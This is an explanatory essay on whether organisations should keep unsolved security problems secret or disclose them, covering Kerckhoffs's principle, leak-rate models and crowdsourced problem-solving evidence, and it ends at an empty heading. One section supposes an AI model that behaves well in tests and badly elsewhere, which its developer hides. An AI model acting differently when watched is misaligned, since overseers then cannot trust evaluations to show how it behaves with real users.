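# Keeping hard problems secret: how security is weighed against the chance of a solution

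## What is at stake when a hard problem is kept within a trusted group?

An organisation that discovers a serious problem it cannot solve has to decide who may know about it. It can keep the problem within a trusted group, which may include employees, cleared officials and outside experts who have signed an agreement, or it can show the problem to capable people beyond that group. Secrecy makes the problem less likely to leak to someone who could use it to do harm, but it also excludes outsiders who might solve it. Cryptographers and soldiers have long disagreed about this choice, and AI companies now face it too.

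Suppose banks and phone makers all over the world use the same cipher, a method of scrambling messages so that only the holder of a secret key can read them. A mathematician at a government agency finds a way to read the messages without the key. Nobody at the agency can see how to repair the cipher, and replacing it everywhere would take years. Telling five colleagues would add five people who might think of a repair. Telling five thousand cryptographers would make a repair much more likely, but it would also make it much more likely that one of them, or someone who reads their email, uses the attack or sells it. Telling nobody is also risky, because someone outside the trusted group may find the same weakness independently, which is called rediscovery. This example is invented, but it is close to a reported case. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that leading AI companies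 had privately told the government of unknown weaknesses in present-day encryption, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, in the Hindustan Times.

### The problem, the solution and the system

People who argue about secrecy often confuse the problem, the solution and the system, any of which an organisation can hide. In the cipher case, the problem is the weakness the mathematician found, the solution would be a repaired design, and the system is the cipher along with the software and machines that run it.

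Hiding the problem reduces the chance of a solution far more than hiding the system or the solution does, because outsiders who have never heard of the weakness have no reason to work on it. They can help only if they first rediscover it and then solve it. When only the system is hidden, outsiders can still do related work. A cryptographer who has never seen a bank's software can study ciphers of the same type, and much of what they learn will apply to the bank's software. Hiding the solution can slow its spread and stop others from checking it, but by then somebody has already found it.

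The problem is often also the most dangerous of the three to release. A precise description of the cipher's weakness gives an attacker most of what they need to read other people's messages. The agency has to weigh that risk against the chance that outsiders might help solve the problem.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The best-known rule about secrecy in security dates from 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not require secrecy, and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) states the modern form of the rule, which is that a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the method of scrambling, as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon phrased it as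 "the enemy knows the system".

*Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), gives two reasons why a key is a better secret than a method. First, users can have different keys in different places and change them often, so losing one does limited damage. Second, if they choose keys at random, they can calculate how hard guessing will be. A key of 128 binary digits has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who tried a trillion a second would need about five billion billion years on average to find the right one.

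An unsolved flaw is a very bad secret by Kerckhoffs's standard, because its owner cannot replace it with another once word gets out, and nobody can calculate the odds that a stranger will think of the same attack.

It does not follow that the agency should publish. The principle is that designers should assume the enemy knows the method and build a system that stays secure anyway. They can do this and still keep the method private. CITP also points out that some organisations have no key to fall back on. A navy moving a troopship across an ocean has to hide the route because it has nothing else to hide. The agency with the broken cipher is in a similar position, since its users' safety already depends on attackers not knowing the flaw. Kerckhoffs's rule explains why this is a bad position but not how to get out of it.

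Security specialists disagree about how long a hard problem can stay within a trusted group. *Security Through Obscurity*, a post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, is by someone who helped to popularise the slogan against obscurity around 1990 and later thought people had taken it too far. It argues that hiding a flaw does protect software because it makes attackers work harder, and that most software in use is safe today partly because nobody hostile has yet found its flaws. But it considers this protection brittle and thinks it is a mistake for owners to try to keep a known flaw secret indefinitely. Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, gives secrecy much less credit and doubts that attackers are unaware of the weak points in the first place. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly flaws are rediscovered, which is a factual question with a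 different answer for each flaw. Both pieces are also mainly about flaws that a software company could fix if it made the effort. Public pressure works well on a company that has neglected a fix, but it helps much less when the company is trying hard and has run out of ideas.

Kerckhoffs favored disclosure. According to Gantmann and Akhawe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, he spent much of his treatise breaking the ciphers of his day, and defended doing so in public by arguing that foreign enemies might easily exploit the same weaknesses. He also thought a remedy was achievable, since officers who learned to break ciphers would stop making the blunders that exposed them.

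### What secrecy costs

The most obvious drawback of keeping a hard problem within a trusted group is that fewer people can work on it. In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, Bellovin and Bush (2002) complain that when professionals withhold a weakness, the wider community has no chance to find solutions, while the same knowledge spreads quickly in parts of the hacker world because sharing it brings status. A dishonest minority can therefore end up knowing more about the weakness than most honest people do.

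A trusted group is also likely to be less varied than the population it comes from. An agency picks people it can vet, who tend to have similar training and already work nearby. If the solution needs an idea from an unfashionable branch of mathematics, doubling the number of similar experts may help very little.

Errors also survive longer in secret, because only colleagues check the repair, and they may share the assumption that makes it wrong. Bellovin and Bush's main evidence for openness is the history of cryptography, in which open analysis has repeatedly exposed weaknesses that a cipher's own designers missed. Many public problems attract nobody, however. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe the security community's faith in "many eyes" but pass on the caveat that openness improves security only if people actually study the code and developers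 promptly fix what they find.

Secrecy also leads to duplicated work. Two agencies that each hide the same weakness will both try the same failed repairs, because neither can warn the other. Compartmentalisation, the practice of letting each person know only what their own task needs, can cause the same waste between teams in a single organisation.

Aiken, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Reclaiming the Future*, a paper for the Computing Research Association, argue that restrictions on how scientists interact inevitably slow progress. That is plausible, but the association represents people who would be subject to the restrictions, and the researchers do not measure how much progress would slow.

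Secrecy also affects who looks for flaws. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) present what they describe as the first game-theoretic model of the subject. Hackers in the model choose which system to search. Good hackers report the flaws they find, while bad hackers exploit them and tend to gain more from a discovery. The chance that hacker *i*, with skill *s*ᵢ, finds a flaw first is *w*(*s*ᵢ) divided by the sum of *w*(*s*ⱼ) over everyone searching the same system, where *w* is a weight that rises with skill. Hackers give up some of their payoff to search a closed system but not an open one.

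Suppose that cost is 3, that a flaw is worth 10 to a criminal and 2 to a researcher hoping for thanks and a small reward, and that each has an even chance of finding it first. The criminal goes ahead because the expected gain of 5 exceeds the cost, while the researcher, who expects to gain only 1, stays away. Park and Park prove that with enough hackers this effect dominates, making a closed system more likely than an open one to have its flaw found first by someone who will exploit it. The number of hackers need not be large. If five on average target a system, the chance that nobody does is below 1 percent.

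The result requires at least some good hackers who can search open systems at no cost. A more serious problem for the broken cipher is that the model ends at discovery and assumes that a flaw found by good hackers will be fixed, which the agency cannot assume. The warning about selection still applies, because the outsiders who keep probing a closed system will tend to be those with the most to gain from breaking it.

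### What openness costs

The obvious risk is a leak, and the harm depends on who receives it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, observe that publication makes little difference to the most capable attackers, who would have found the knowledge anyway, or to the least capable, who cannot use it. It matters most to those in between, who are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to come up with it. For the cipher, these might be criminal gangs with good programmers but no research mathematicians.

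Shevlane and Dafoe weigh this against the benefits to defenders, who gain ideas for a solution, earlier warning and more people working on the problem. These benefits depend on an effective defence being possible and on people being able to adopt it cheaply. Software often meets both conditions. Their counterexample is a published method for deriving a building's master key from an ordinary key, where the only complete fix was to give up master keys. An unsolved problem adds a further difficulty, because nobody knows in advance whether a solution exists. If the cipher can't be repaired, five thousand cryptographers will have learned how to break it and produced nothing except perhaps the knowledge that everyone should stop using it.

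Disclosure is also irreversible. Schneier rightly argues against relying on secrets because a lost secret is lost forever. But the same fact is a reason to delay disclosure, since the agency can still publish next year what it withholds today.

Helping rivals is a separate harm, since a rival can benefit without attacking anyone. Aiken and colleagues defend open science but accept that some countries exploit the openness of American research to gain an unfair advantage. A company that publishes its hardest problem shows competitors where it is stuck, and probably a good deal about how it got there.

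Alarm is harder to classify because it can do harm or good. News of the weakness might drive customers to a worse cipher, or frighten them when there is nothing useful they can do. But alarm might also be the most valuable result of disclosure, because people who know about a risk can reduce their exposure before anyone has a repair. An organisation can sometimes raise the alarm without revealing the problem. Windows Central's *Do not ignore this. This is no longer a drill* reported that, during the December 2026 warning, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare confirmed receiving a briefing, called the matter urgent, and said that the details would have to wait. The advice was to move to newer ciphers, which is possible only when newer ciphers exist.

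Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, classifies such decisions by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The open-source programmer's habit of publishing makes sense when disclosure mainly helps defenders, and the military habit of silence makes sense when it mainly helps attackers. The broken cipher is awkward because disclosure would greatly help both, so neither habit can simply be applied. Swire adds that secrecy is far less effective when attackers can probe a defence repeatedly and with little effort, as they can with encryption. The agency can therefore count on less time, but it still has to decide whom to consult.

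### Why an AI company might hide a safety problem

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models, whether or not it has been released. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability rather than by a fixed threshold of size or computing power, because the boundary keeps moving. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, though researchers use the word in several incompatible ways, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Scientists know little about what goals today's models have, if any, so in practice most alignment work concerns whether the models behave as intended.

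Suppose a company finds that its newest model behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, and that no training method it has tried fixes this. The company has several reasons to keep the problem secret. A full description might show other people how to trigger the bad behaviour on purpose, expose training methods the company regards as trade secrets, or help a competitor. It would certainly draw attention from customers and regulators. An outsider who hears only that the matter is confidential cannot tell whether the company is protecting the public, itself, or both.

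The comparison with ciphers is imperfect. Hall and colleagues note that a security engineer can usually separate a system's design from the private data inside it, whereas a model's behaviour is hard to separate from its training data. Explaining an AI problem properly may therefore mean revealing part of the system. Shevlane and Dafoe add that many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which are harder to change than a line of code. Both are reasons for caution about publishing. A reason for openness is that a badly aligned model can do harm while only its developers know of the problem, whereas a cipher's weakness does no harm until somebody finds it.

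A middle option between full secrecy and publication is to let an outside auditor, independent of the AI company, check its models or safety claims. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential, but also that the public is right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". They want auditors to have deep, secure access to information that the company does not publish, including how it uses models internally before any release. Such an auditor joins the trusted group and can catch errors or contradict a false reassurance. But Brundage and colleagues designed their proposal to verify claims and practices, and an auditor who confirms that a problem is real may not have tried to solve it.

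## How can the chance of a solution be weighed against the chance of a leak?

Telling more people about a secret problem makes both a solution and a leak more likely, so whether to tell more people depends on which chance grows faster. A small model makes the two easier to compare. Both the model and its numbers are invented for illustration.

### A race between a repair and harm

Suppose the agency with the broken cipher tells *n* people about the weakness. The agency succeeds if one of them finds a repair before the secret leaks or harm occurs some other way, such as through an accident or because a stranger rediscovers the weakness.

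A single expert finds a repair at a rate of *s* per year. Because people's ideas overlap, a group of *n* is less than *n* times as fast. Its rate is *s*·*n*ᵃ, where *a* is less than 1. When *a* is 0.5, a hundred people are only ten times as fast as one. Each person is a separate leak risk, with a rate of *l*, so the group's leak rate is *l*·*n*. Rediscovery and accidents happen at a rate of *r*, whatever the size of the group.

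If these rates stay constant, the chance that the repair comes first is its share of the total:

chance of solving first = *s*·*n*ᵃ / (*s*·*n*ᵃ + *l*·*n* + *r*)

A constant rate means that an expert who has failed for five years is no closer to a solution than on the first day. This assumption fits a problem that needs one insight better than one that needs years of steady engineering. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) makes the same assumption about scientists racing to solve an important problem, and cites evidence that researchers produce patents and papers over their careers roughly as the assumption predicts.

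If *s* = 0.02, *a* = 0.5, *l* = 0.001 and *r* = 0.1, a lone expert would take 50 years on average to find a repair, one informed person in a thousand would leak each year, and a stranger would find the weakness about once a decade.

| People told | Solution rate per year | Leak rate per year | Chance of solving first | Average wait until something happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 16.5% | 8.3 years |
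| 10 | 0.063 | 0.01 | 36.5% | 5.8 years |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 50% | 2.5 years |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 1 | 36.5% | 7 months |
| 10,000 | 2 | 10 | 16.5% | 1 month |

A group of ten people and a group of a thousand have the same chance of success, but the most likely outcome with the smaller group is that a stranger finds the weakness first, while with the larger group it is a leak. The smaller group also gives the agency more than five extra years on average. The formula doesn't include the value of that time, but it might matter a great deal to the agency, which could use it to replace the cipher.

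### The best size for the group

Finding the best size takes only a little algebra. Enlarging the group by 1 percent raises the solution rate by about *a* percent. It raises the combined rate of leaks and other harm by less than 1 percent, because only the leaks grow. That increase is *l*·*n* / (*l*·*n* + *r*) percent. Growth is worthwhile as long as the first percentage is larger than the second, and the best size is where they are equal:

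*n*\* = *a*·*r* / ((1 − *a*)·*l*)

With the numbers above, *n*\* is 100. When *a* is 0.5, the formula reduces to adding people until a leak is as likely as rediscovery.

The agency doesn't need to get the number exactly right. Telling 50 people or 200 instead of 100 lowers the chance of success only from 50 percent to 48.5 percent. Only an error by a factor of ten or more reduces it seriously.

Making people more careful helps more than choosing the right number of people. Halving the leak rate *l* doubles the best group size to 200 and raises the chance of success to about 59 percent, because an organisation can consult more people at the same total risk of a leak. Organisations can lower the leak rate in several ways, including giving outsiders a stand-in problem to work on.

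If *r* is zero, the best group is a single expert working alone, who has a 95 percent chance of solving the problem before leaking it. But the average wait is 48 years, so this suits only an organisation that can wait indefinitely and is not worried about rediscovery.

The best group size is larger when rediscovery is more likely, which goes against the instinct to tighten secrecy when a rival seems close. If rediscovery becomes five times as likely, with *r* at 0.5, the best size rises from 100 to 500. The chance of success still drops to 31 percent, but it would be 25 percent if the agency kept the group at 100.

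The overlap between people's ideas matters even more. At *a* = 0.9, the best size is 900 and the chance of success is about 90 percent. As *a* approaches 1, the best size grows without limit, because each new person then adds as much to the solution rate as the first one did.

The formula for *n*\* does not include the difficulty of the problem. If the cipher is twice as hard to repair, so that *s* is 0.01, the chance of success at the best size falls from 50 percent to 33 percent, but the best size is still 100. In this model, a problem's difficulty therefore doesn't imply that everyone must work on it or that publishing it would be pointless, though people often argue that it does. Difficulty could still matter indirectly if an unusual background helps most with harder problems, since that would raise *a*.

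### How much do extra people help?

Other researchers use the same kind of curve. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) raises total AI research effort to a power no greater than 1, as a penalty for working in parallel. Growth economists call this problem "stepping on toes". Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled published estimates of the exponent and found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. If *a* is 0.2, the agency's best group shrinks to 25 people and its chance of success falls to 23 percent.

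That is probably too pessimistic for a single problem. The estimates come from research on economic growth, not from groups working on one problem, and they tend to be higher when economists measure research by labour, which is closer to counting people. Even so, they give reason to doubt that a group twice as large will be nearly twice as fast.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, doubts that the curve is a power law, because a power law has no ceiling and so implies that enough people could solve any problem by tomorrow. In Trammell's counterexample, the owner of a robot factory wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because each improvement has to be built and tested before the next one can start. If only 60 people can usefully work on the cipher at once,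 the agency should stop at 60 even though the formula gives 100, because each extra person would raise the leak rate without helping to solve the cipher.

An agency could run thousands of copies of an AI model on its problem without telling another human. But Trammell notes that the copies currently share biases to a degree that severely limits them, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Copies that think alike have a low *a*, so human outsiders may still be worth the risk.

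### Estimating the leak rate

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to measure the leak rate per person to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon have come out. In his model, each member independently has a small chance *p* per year of exposing the conspiracy, and one leak is enough to end it. The chance of a leak in a year among *N* people is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For small groups this is almost exactly *p*·*N*, the same as *l*·*n* in the model above.

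Grimes took three secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time each came out. This assumption gives a minimum value for *p*.

| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
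| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

At the lowest of these rates, up to about 2,500 people could share a secret for five years with a 5 percent risk of exposure, and up to 125 could share one for a century at the same risk.

The spread in these estimates makes them hard to use. With *a* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.1, the agency should tell about 400 people if the FBI rate is right, and about 24,000 if the PRISM rate is right. Both are far more than the 100 in the illustration, where the leak rate is four times Grimes's highest estimate.

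The headcounts are also guesses. The figure for PRISM is the entire staff of the National Security Agency. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, thinks that only hundreds of people, or even tens, may have known about the program. If 300 people knew, the leak rate per person was a hundred times higher than Grimes calculated. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues more generally that an institution's size is almost no guide to how many people in it could expose a particular secret.

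Other errors push the estimate in the opposite direction. Grimes looked only at secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted the Tuskegee deception from 1947, when doctors could have given the men penicillin, although it began in 1932. Using the full 40 years lowers the Tuskegee rate to about 2.6 per million. So it isn't clear whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

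Grimes acknowledged that using exposed cases may have biased the estimate, and deliberately chose large headcounts and the lowest leak rate. These choices favored the conspirators, which was cautious for an argument that conspiracies fail but is reckless for an agency deciding how many people to tell. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reused the same rate, so it adds no new evidence about how often people leak.

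The 2016 paper also contained a mathematical mistake. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that, under the paper's equation, the total chance that a conspiracy had already been exposed fell as its members died, which is impossible. Grimes (2016) fixed the equation in *Correction*. The mistake doesn't affect groups of constant size, the only ones that matter here. In the discussion that nmrqip started, the paper's handling editor defended the three estimates as better than none. That is fair, but they can't support a precise decision.

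A bigger difficulty is that these were all cases of employees telling the public about wrongdoing, while the agency is more worried about someone secretly selling the weakness or having it stolen. That kind of leak may never be discovered. Hagen points out that many public leaks change nothing. In 2006 a technician at the telephone company AT&T alleged that it was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data, but little happened until Edward Snowden produced proof seven years later. This offers little reassurance about a secret sale, because a buyer can test a cipher's weakness without having to trust the seller.

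Leak rates also change over time. Justice Department figures published by the Federation of American Scientists (2019) show that US agencies reported 120 suspected criminal leaks of classified information in 2017, against an average of 39 a year from 2009 to 2016. The Federation's earlier figures show only 18 in 2015, and the U.S. Department of Justice gives 55 for 2020. The number of people with access can hardly have grown nearly sevenfold from 2015 to 2017, as the reports did, though some of the jump may reflect agencies' willingness to report leaks.

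Since a leak can't be undone and the leak rate is this uncertain, it makes sense to start with fewer people than the formula gives. Starting with slightly too few loses little, as the 48.5 percent for a group of 50 shows.

### When a leak is not the end

The formula treats a leak as total defeat, which is often too pessimistic. News of the weakness might reach honest cryptographers as well as criminals, and one of the cryptographers might find a way to fix it.

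Suppose a repair scores 1, rediscovery scores 0 and a leak scores 0.5. The 0.5 could mean that a leak does half as much damage as rediscovery, or that outsiders have an even chance of repairing the cipher before anyone exploits it. The best group size then grows from 100 people to 400. Difficulty also starts to matter, since halving *s* raises the best size to about 750. The earlier result that difficulty makes no difference holds only when a leak is as bad as rediscovery. Harder problems justify wider groups if a leak would bring in good solvers.

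The background risk may not stay constant either. One of the factors Swire uses to decide whether secrecy works is how much an attacker learns from each attack, though Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes that the model only ranks its factors as high or low. If attackers learn a lot from each attempt, *r* rises as they keep trying, and a group that was the right size last year is now too small. An agency in that position should plan to widen the group in stages.

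People also differ in skill and trustworthiness, so the agency has to choose whom to tell as well as how many. Adding someone helps if what they add to the solution rate, divided by what they add to the leak rate, is greater than the current odds of success. In the illustration, the odds are even with a hundred people, so a newcomer helps only if they are more likely to solve the problem than to leak it. An average newcomer adds about 0.001 to each rate and makes no difference. A specialist from a neglected field who adds 0.01 to the solution rate is worth telling even if they are twice as likely as the others to leak. An administrator who needs to know but can't help solve the problem always lowers the chance of success. This is the sound part of the case for compartmentalisation.

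### Being told about a problem and working on it

So far we have assumed that everyone who knows about the weakness works on it. That is reasonable for employees, who can be assigned to it, but outsiders have to decide that it is worth their time. The share who do may not be fixed, but if it is, the best group size doesn't change, because a lower share has the same effect as a harder problem.

Bergstrom and colleagues model how a scientist decides whether to enter a race to solve a problem. In their model, a scientist who enters pays a fixed cost to start and gives up other work until somebody wins. Only the winner gets the prize. A scientist's speed at solving problems is proportional to their skill and equipment.

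In one example, Alice has 10 units of this "scientific capital", Bob has 5 and Carol has 4. The prize is 20 and the entry cost is 4. If Alice and Bob race each other, Alice can expect to gain 6 and Bob 1. Carol would lose 0.84 by joining them, so she stays out. Another outcome, in which Carol enters and Bob doesn't, is also stable, but Bergstrom and colleagues argue that it is less plausible because Bob has more to lose from staying out by mistake.

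This weakens the case for wide disclosure, because telling Carol adds to the leak rate without adding to the solution rate. A thousand people might learn of the weakness while only the few best equipped to repair it try. The agency can persuade more people to try by raising the prize. In this example, a prize of 25 would be enough for Carol to attempt a repair.

Sharing progress can also discourage people from continuing. Bergstrom and colleagues imagine two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, with 10 and 6 units of capital, studying how a bacterium spread from songbirds to poultry. The work has two equally difficult stages, the first with a reward of 60 and an entry cost of 1, and the second with a reward of 30 and an entry cost of 6. If they publish after each stage, both enter the first but only Daniela continues, because Elton would expect to lose about 0.4 in the second. If they can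 publish only the complete solution, Elton has to do both stages to earn anything, and he expects to gain by trying.

Without sharing, the full solution arrives only about 5 percent sooner on average, after 2.31 units of time instead of 2.44, even though each scientist has to repeat the other's work. Bergstrom and colleagues also calculate that society is better off without sharing, with a net benefit of 55.28 compared with 51.03. Those totals don't seem to follow from the example's inputs. Charging each scientist's entry costs and discounting the later work gives about 45 without sharing and 54 with it, mainly because without sharing both scientists have to pay for both stages. So the example supports the claim that sharing can slow a solution down, but not the claim that it leaves society worse off.

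The model also doesn't support hiding the problem itself. Everyone in it knows from the start that the problem exists and matters, and only each scientist's progress is secret.

In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) ran an experiment in which 733 people spent two weeks improving an algorithm for a biology problem. Some groups could see and reuse one another's intermediate solutions, while others saw nothing until the end. Sharing reduced participation and effort, as Bergstrom and colleagues would predict, but it produced better solutions on average because people built on the approaches that were already working. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against generalising from this result because it comes from a single, artificial setting.

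Sharing also narrowed the range of approaches people tried, which may be worth accepting only when somebody already has a method worth improving. The Innovation Growth Lab, which summarises research on innovation for policymakers, suggests that holding results back until the end could work better when no viable solution exists, because it encourages people to test a wider variety of ideas. The agency could therefore tell several teams about the weakness but let them work separately at first. The teams might duplicate some effort, but their repairs would be less likely to all start from the same idea.

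## How much does shutting outsiders out lower the chance of a solution?

In the model above, the best size for the trusted group depends heavily on *a*, which measures how much each extra person adds, and 0.5 was only an illustrative value. Better evidence comes from companies that couldn't solve a problem in their own laboratories and then tried broadcast search, which means publishing the problem to many unknown solvers and rewarding whoever solves it.

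### Problems that companies could not solve themselves

InnoCentive, a website that grew out of the drug company Eli Lilly, began broadcasting scientific problems in 2001. *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007) studied 166 problems that 26 companies posted there between June 2001 and January 2005. Most of the companies had already tried to solve their problems themselves, some for several years. Any of the more than 80,000 scientists in InnoCentive's network, spread over more than 150 countries, could read a full problem after accepting a confidentiality agreement. The company that posted the problem offered a prize, averaging about $30,000, and paid only if it judged a solution good enough.

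Outsiders solved 49 of the 166 problems, or 29.5 percent. On average, about 240 people read each full problem statement and 10 submitted a solution. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009), which analysed the same contests in more detail, reports that winning solutions arrived an average of 84 days after posting.

Companies showed a full problem statement about 800 times for every problem that outsiders solved. Only one reader in 24 submitted anything, so an organisation worried about leaks would be disclosing its problem mostly to people who offer no solution.

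These figures allow a rough check on the model. A 29.5 percent chance of success over 166 days, the average time a problem stayed open, corresponds to about 0.77 solutions per year. The numbers in the cipher illustration would give 240 people a rate of only 0.31 per year. The comparison is loose because the contests probably mixed fairly easy problems with hopeless ones, but it does not suggest that the illustration exaggerated what outsiders can do.

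The average is a poor guide to any particular problem, though. Outsiders solved five of the seven biology problems and 22 of the 71 about synthesising chemicals, but only one of the 13 about polymers and none of the 11 in biochemistry. The solutions also varied in size. A written proposal was enough for 42 percent of the problems, and a few companies offered $2,000 for only a plan for making a molecule.

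### Who found the answers

One company's drug researchers saw an abnormality in a study and could not work out what it meant for the drug's toxicity. They consulted leading toxicologists inside and outside the company, who could not explain it either. The company then posted the problem, and within weeks a scientist with a doctorate in protein crystallography (the study of proteins through the crystals they form) solved it using methods common in her field.

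This company had not been especially secretive. It had already asked outside experts, but they were the experts anyone would have thought of asking.

Even very good judges can be wrong about which field will produce a solution. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. Jeppesen and Lakhani recall that Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser to the board that ran the prize, insisted that only astronomical methods could work. John Harrison, a little-known carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, eventually provided the practical solution with a better clock. If the problem had been secret and Newton had chosen whom to tell, he probably would not have chosen Harrison.

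Stories like these are easy to pick after the fact, so statistics are better evidence. Scientists joining InnoCentive chose their interests from a list of 56, and Lakhani and colleagues counted how many different interests each problem's submitters had between them. Problems were more likely to be solved when their submitters had a greater variety of interests, and an increase of one standard deviation raised the estimated chance by 39 percent. Once the researchers had adjusted for variety, the number of submissions made no detectable difference. Success was also more likely when each submitter listed only a few interests, so the most useful crowd seems to be a mix of different specialists rather than a group of generalists.

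The number of submissions may also matter. Jeppesen and Lakhani report that solved problems drew 16.8 submissions on average and unsolved ones only 7.0. Another submitter can only increase the number of different interests or leave it unchanged, so the effects of number and variety are hard to separate, especially with 132 problems in the regression. An organisation that doesn't know which fields to invite will usually have to invite more people to get more variety. The variety may also partly reflect the problem itself, since a problem that people can approach from many directions will attract many kinds of scientist and is probably easier to solve.

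Jeppesen and Lakhani also asked the people who had submitted solutions to place the problem on a seven-point scale from inside their own field to outside it. Each step further out raised the odds of winning by about 3 percent. The effect is small and rests on the answers of 39 winners. Without the people who had worked in teams, it was no longer statistically significant by the usual standards. The tendency that the crystallographer illustrates may therefore be quite weak.

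Women who submitted solutions were also more likely than men to win. Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute this to the exclusion of capable women with fresh approaches from the inner circles of science. Only seven of the winners in the survey were women, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. But a trusted group that recruits through established circles will miss the same people.

Nearly three quarters of the winners surveyed said their solution built partly or wholly on something they or somebody else had already developed, and winners spent an average of only 74 hours on the work. Often the outsider's contribution was to recognise that an existing method would fit. Secrecy therefore lowers the chance of a solution most when the needed method already exists in a field that the trusted group doesn't follow. If nobody has developed it yet, 240 readers with limited spare time are much less likely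 to produce it.

### What the companies might have done alone

There was no comparison group, so the 29.5 percent success rate doesn't show how much secrecy lowers the chance of a solution. Nobody knows how many of the 166 problems the companies would have solved if they had kept them in-house and spent another six months and $30,000 on each. Secrecy would have lowered the chance of a solution by about 30 percentage points if they would have solved none, and by about 10 if they would have solved a fifth. Lakhani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data for this comparison, although the companies' earlier failures suggest that they would have solved few.

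The companies also chose which problems to post. Jeppesen and Lakhani warn that the companies may have picked problems that were strategically unimportant or looked solvable from outside. The most sensitive problems are probably missing, since a company afraid of exposing its research plans would not have posted them. Every problem also had to fit into a two- or three-page statement with a clear test of success, and outsiders can do much less with a problem whose owner can't say what a solution would look like.

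Two of the four researchers on the first study worked for InnoCentive, and Lakhani joined its scientific advisory board after the analysis was complete. The two academics designed the research and analysed the data. The number of solved problems is also hard to inflate, because a problem counted only if a company had paid for the answer. The researchers' ties to InnoCentive are more of a concern for the interpretation, such as the suggestion that more openness would raise success rates further.

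### More rivals and less effort

Outsiders who take up a problem may try less hard when they know many others are working on it, because each has a smaller chance of winning. Economists have often recommended small contests for this reason, and in some models the ideal number of contestants is two. The opposing argument is that each additional contestant adds another chance of an exceptionally good idea.

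Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested both ideas with data from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and software scored their programs on correctness and on how quickly they finished. TopCoder divided the several hundred people in each contest into online "rooms" of up to 20. Every room in a division got the same problems, but people competed mainly against others in their own room. Because some people who signed up didn't appear, the number in a room varied, usually between 15 and 20. The researchers could therefore compare people who worked on the same problem at the same time against different numbers of rivals. They had 9,661 observations, each of one room working on one problem, and they adjusted for the skill of the people in the room.

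Each extra rival lowered the average score by about 4.6 points, from a typical level of 283. The best score in the room fell by about 5.5 points per extra rival on problems from a single area of programming, but rose by about 2.2 points on problems that combined several areas. The best score averaged 314, and going from 15 contestants to 20 would lower it by about 27 points on the first type of problem and raise it by about 11 on the second.

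In a typical single-area problem, programmers had to calculate how many overlapping playing cards it takes to extend a given length past the edge of a table. Those who knew the standard mathematics could solve it, and 82 percent of the submissions were correct. Another problem, which combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, required them to calculate the chance that players in a three-a-side basketball game would get into position and score. Of the 338 people who opened it, only 47 submitted a program that passed the tests. One participant recalled that almost everyone who solved it used a different method.

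When the method is well known, adding contestants does little except discourage effort. When nobody is sure how to begin, each contestant makes a separate attempt to find an approach, which can make up for the lost effort. So *a* in the model depends on the problem as well as on the people. The agency has little reason to tell more people if repairing the cipher is a long but routine engineering job, but much more reason if its experts don't know where to start.

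The contrast between the two types of problem is statistically significant, but judging by the standard errors, the gain of 2.2 points could be due to chance. The contests are also very different from a secret research problem. TopCoder's staff already knew that each problem had a solution, and the effect of moving from 15 people to 20 is weak evidence for the effect of moving from 15 to 1,500. The loss of effort may not apply to employees, since they get a salary whether or not a colleague solves the problem first.

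### What wartime secrecy did to later research

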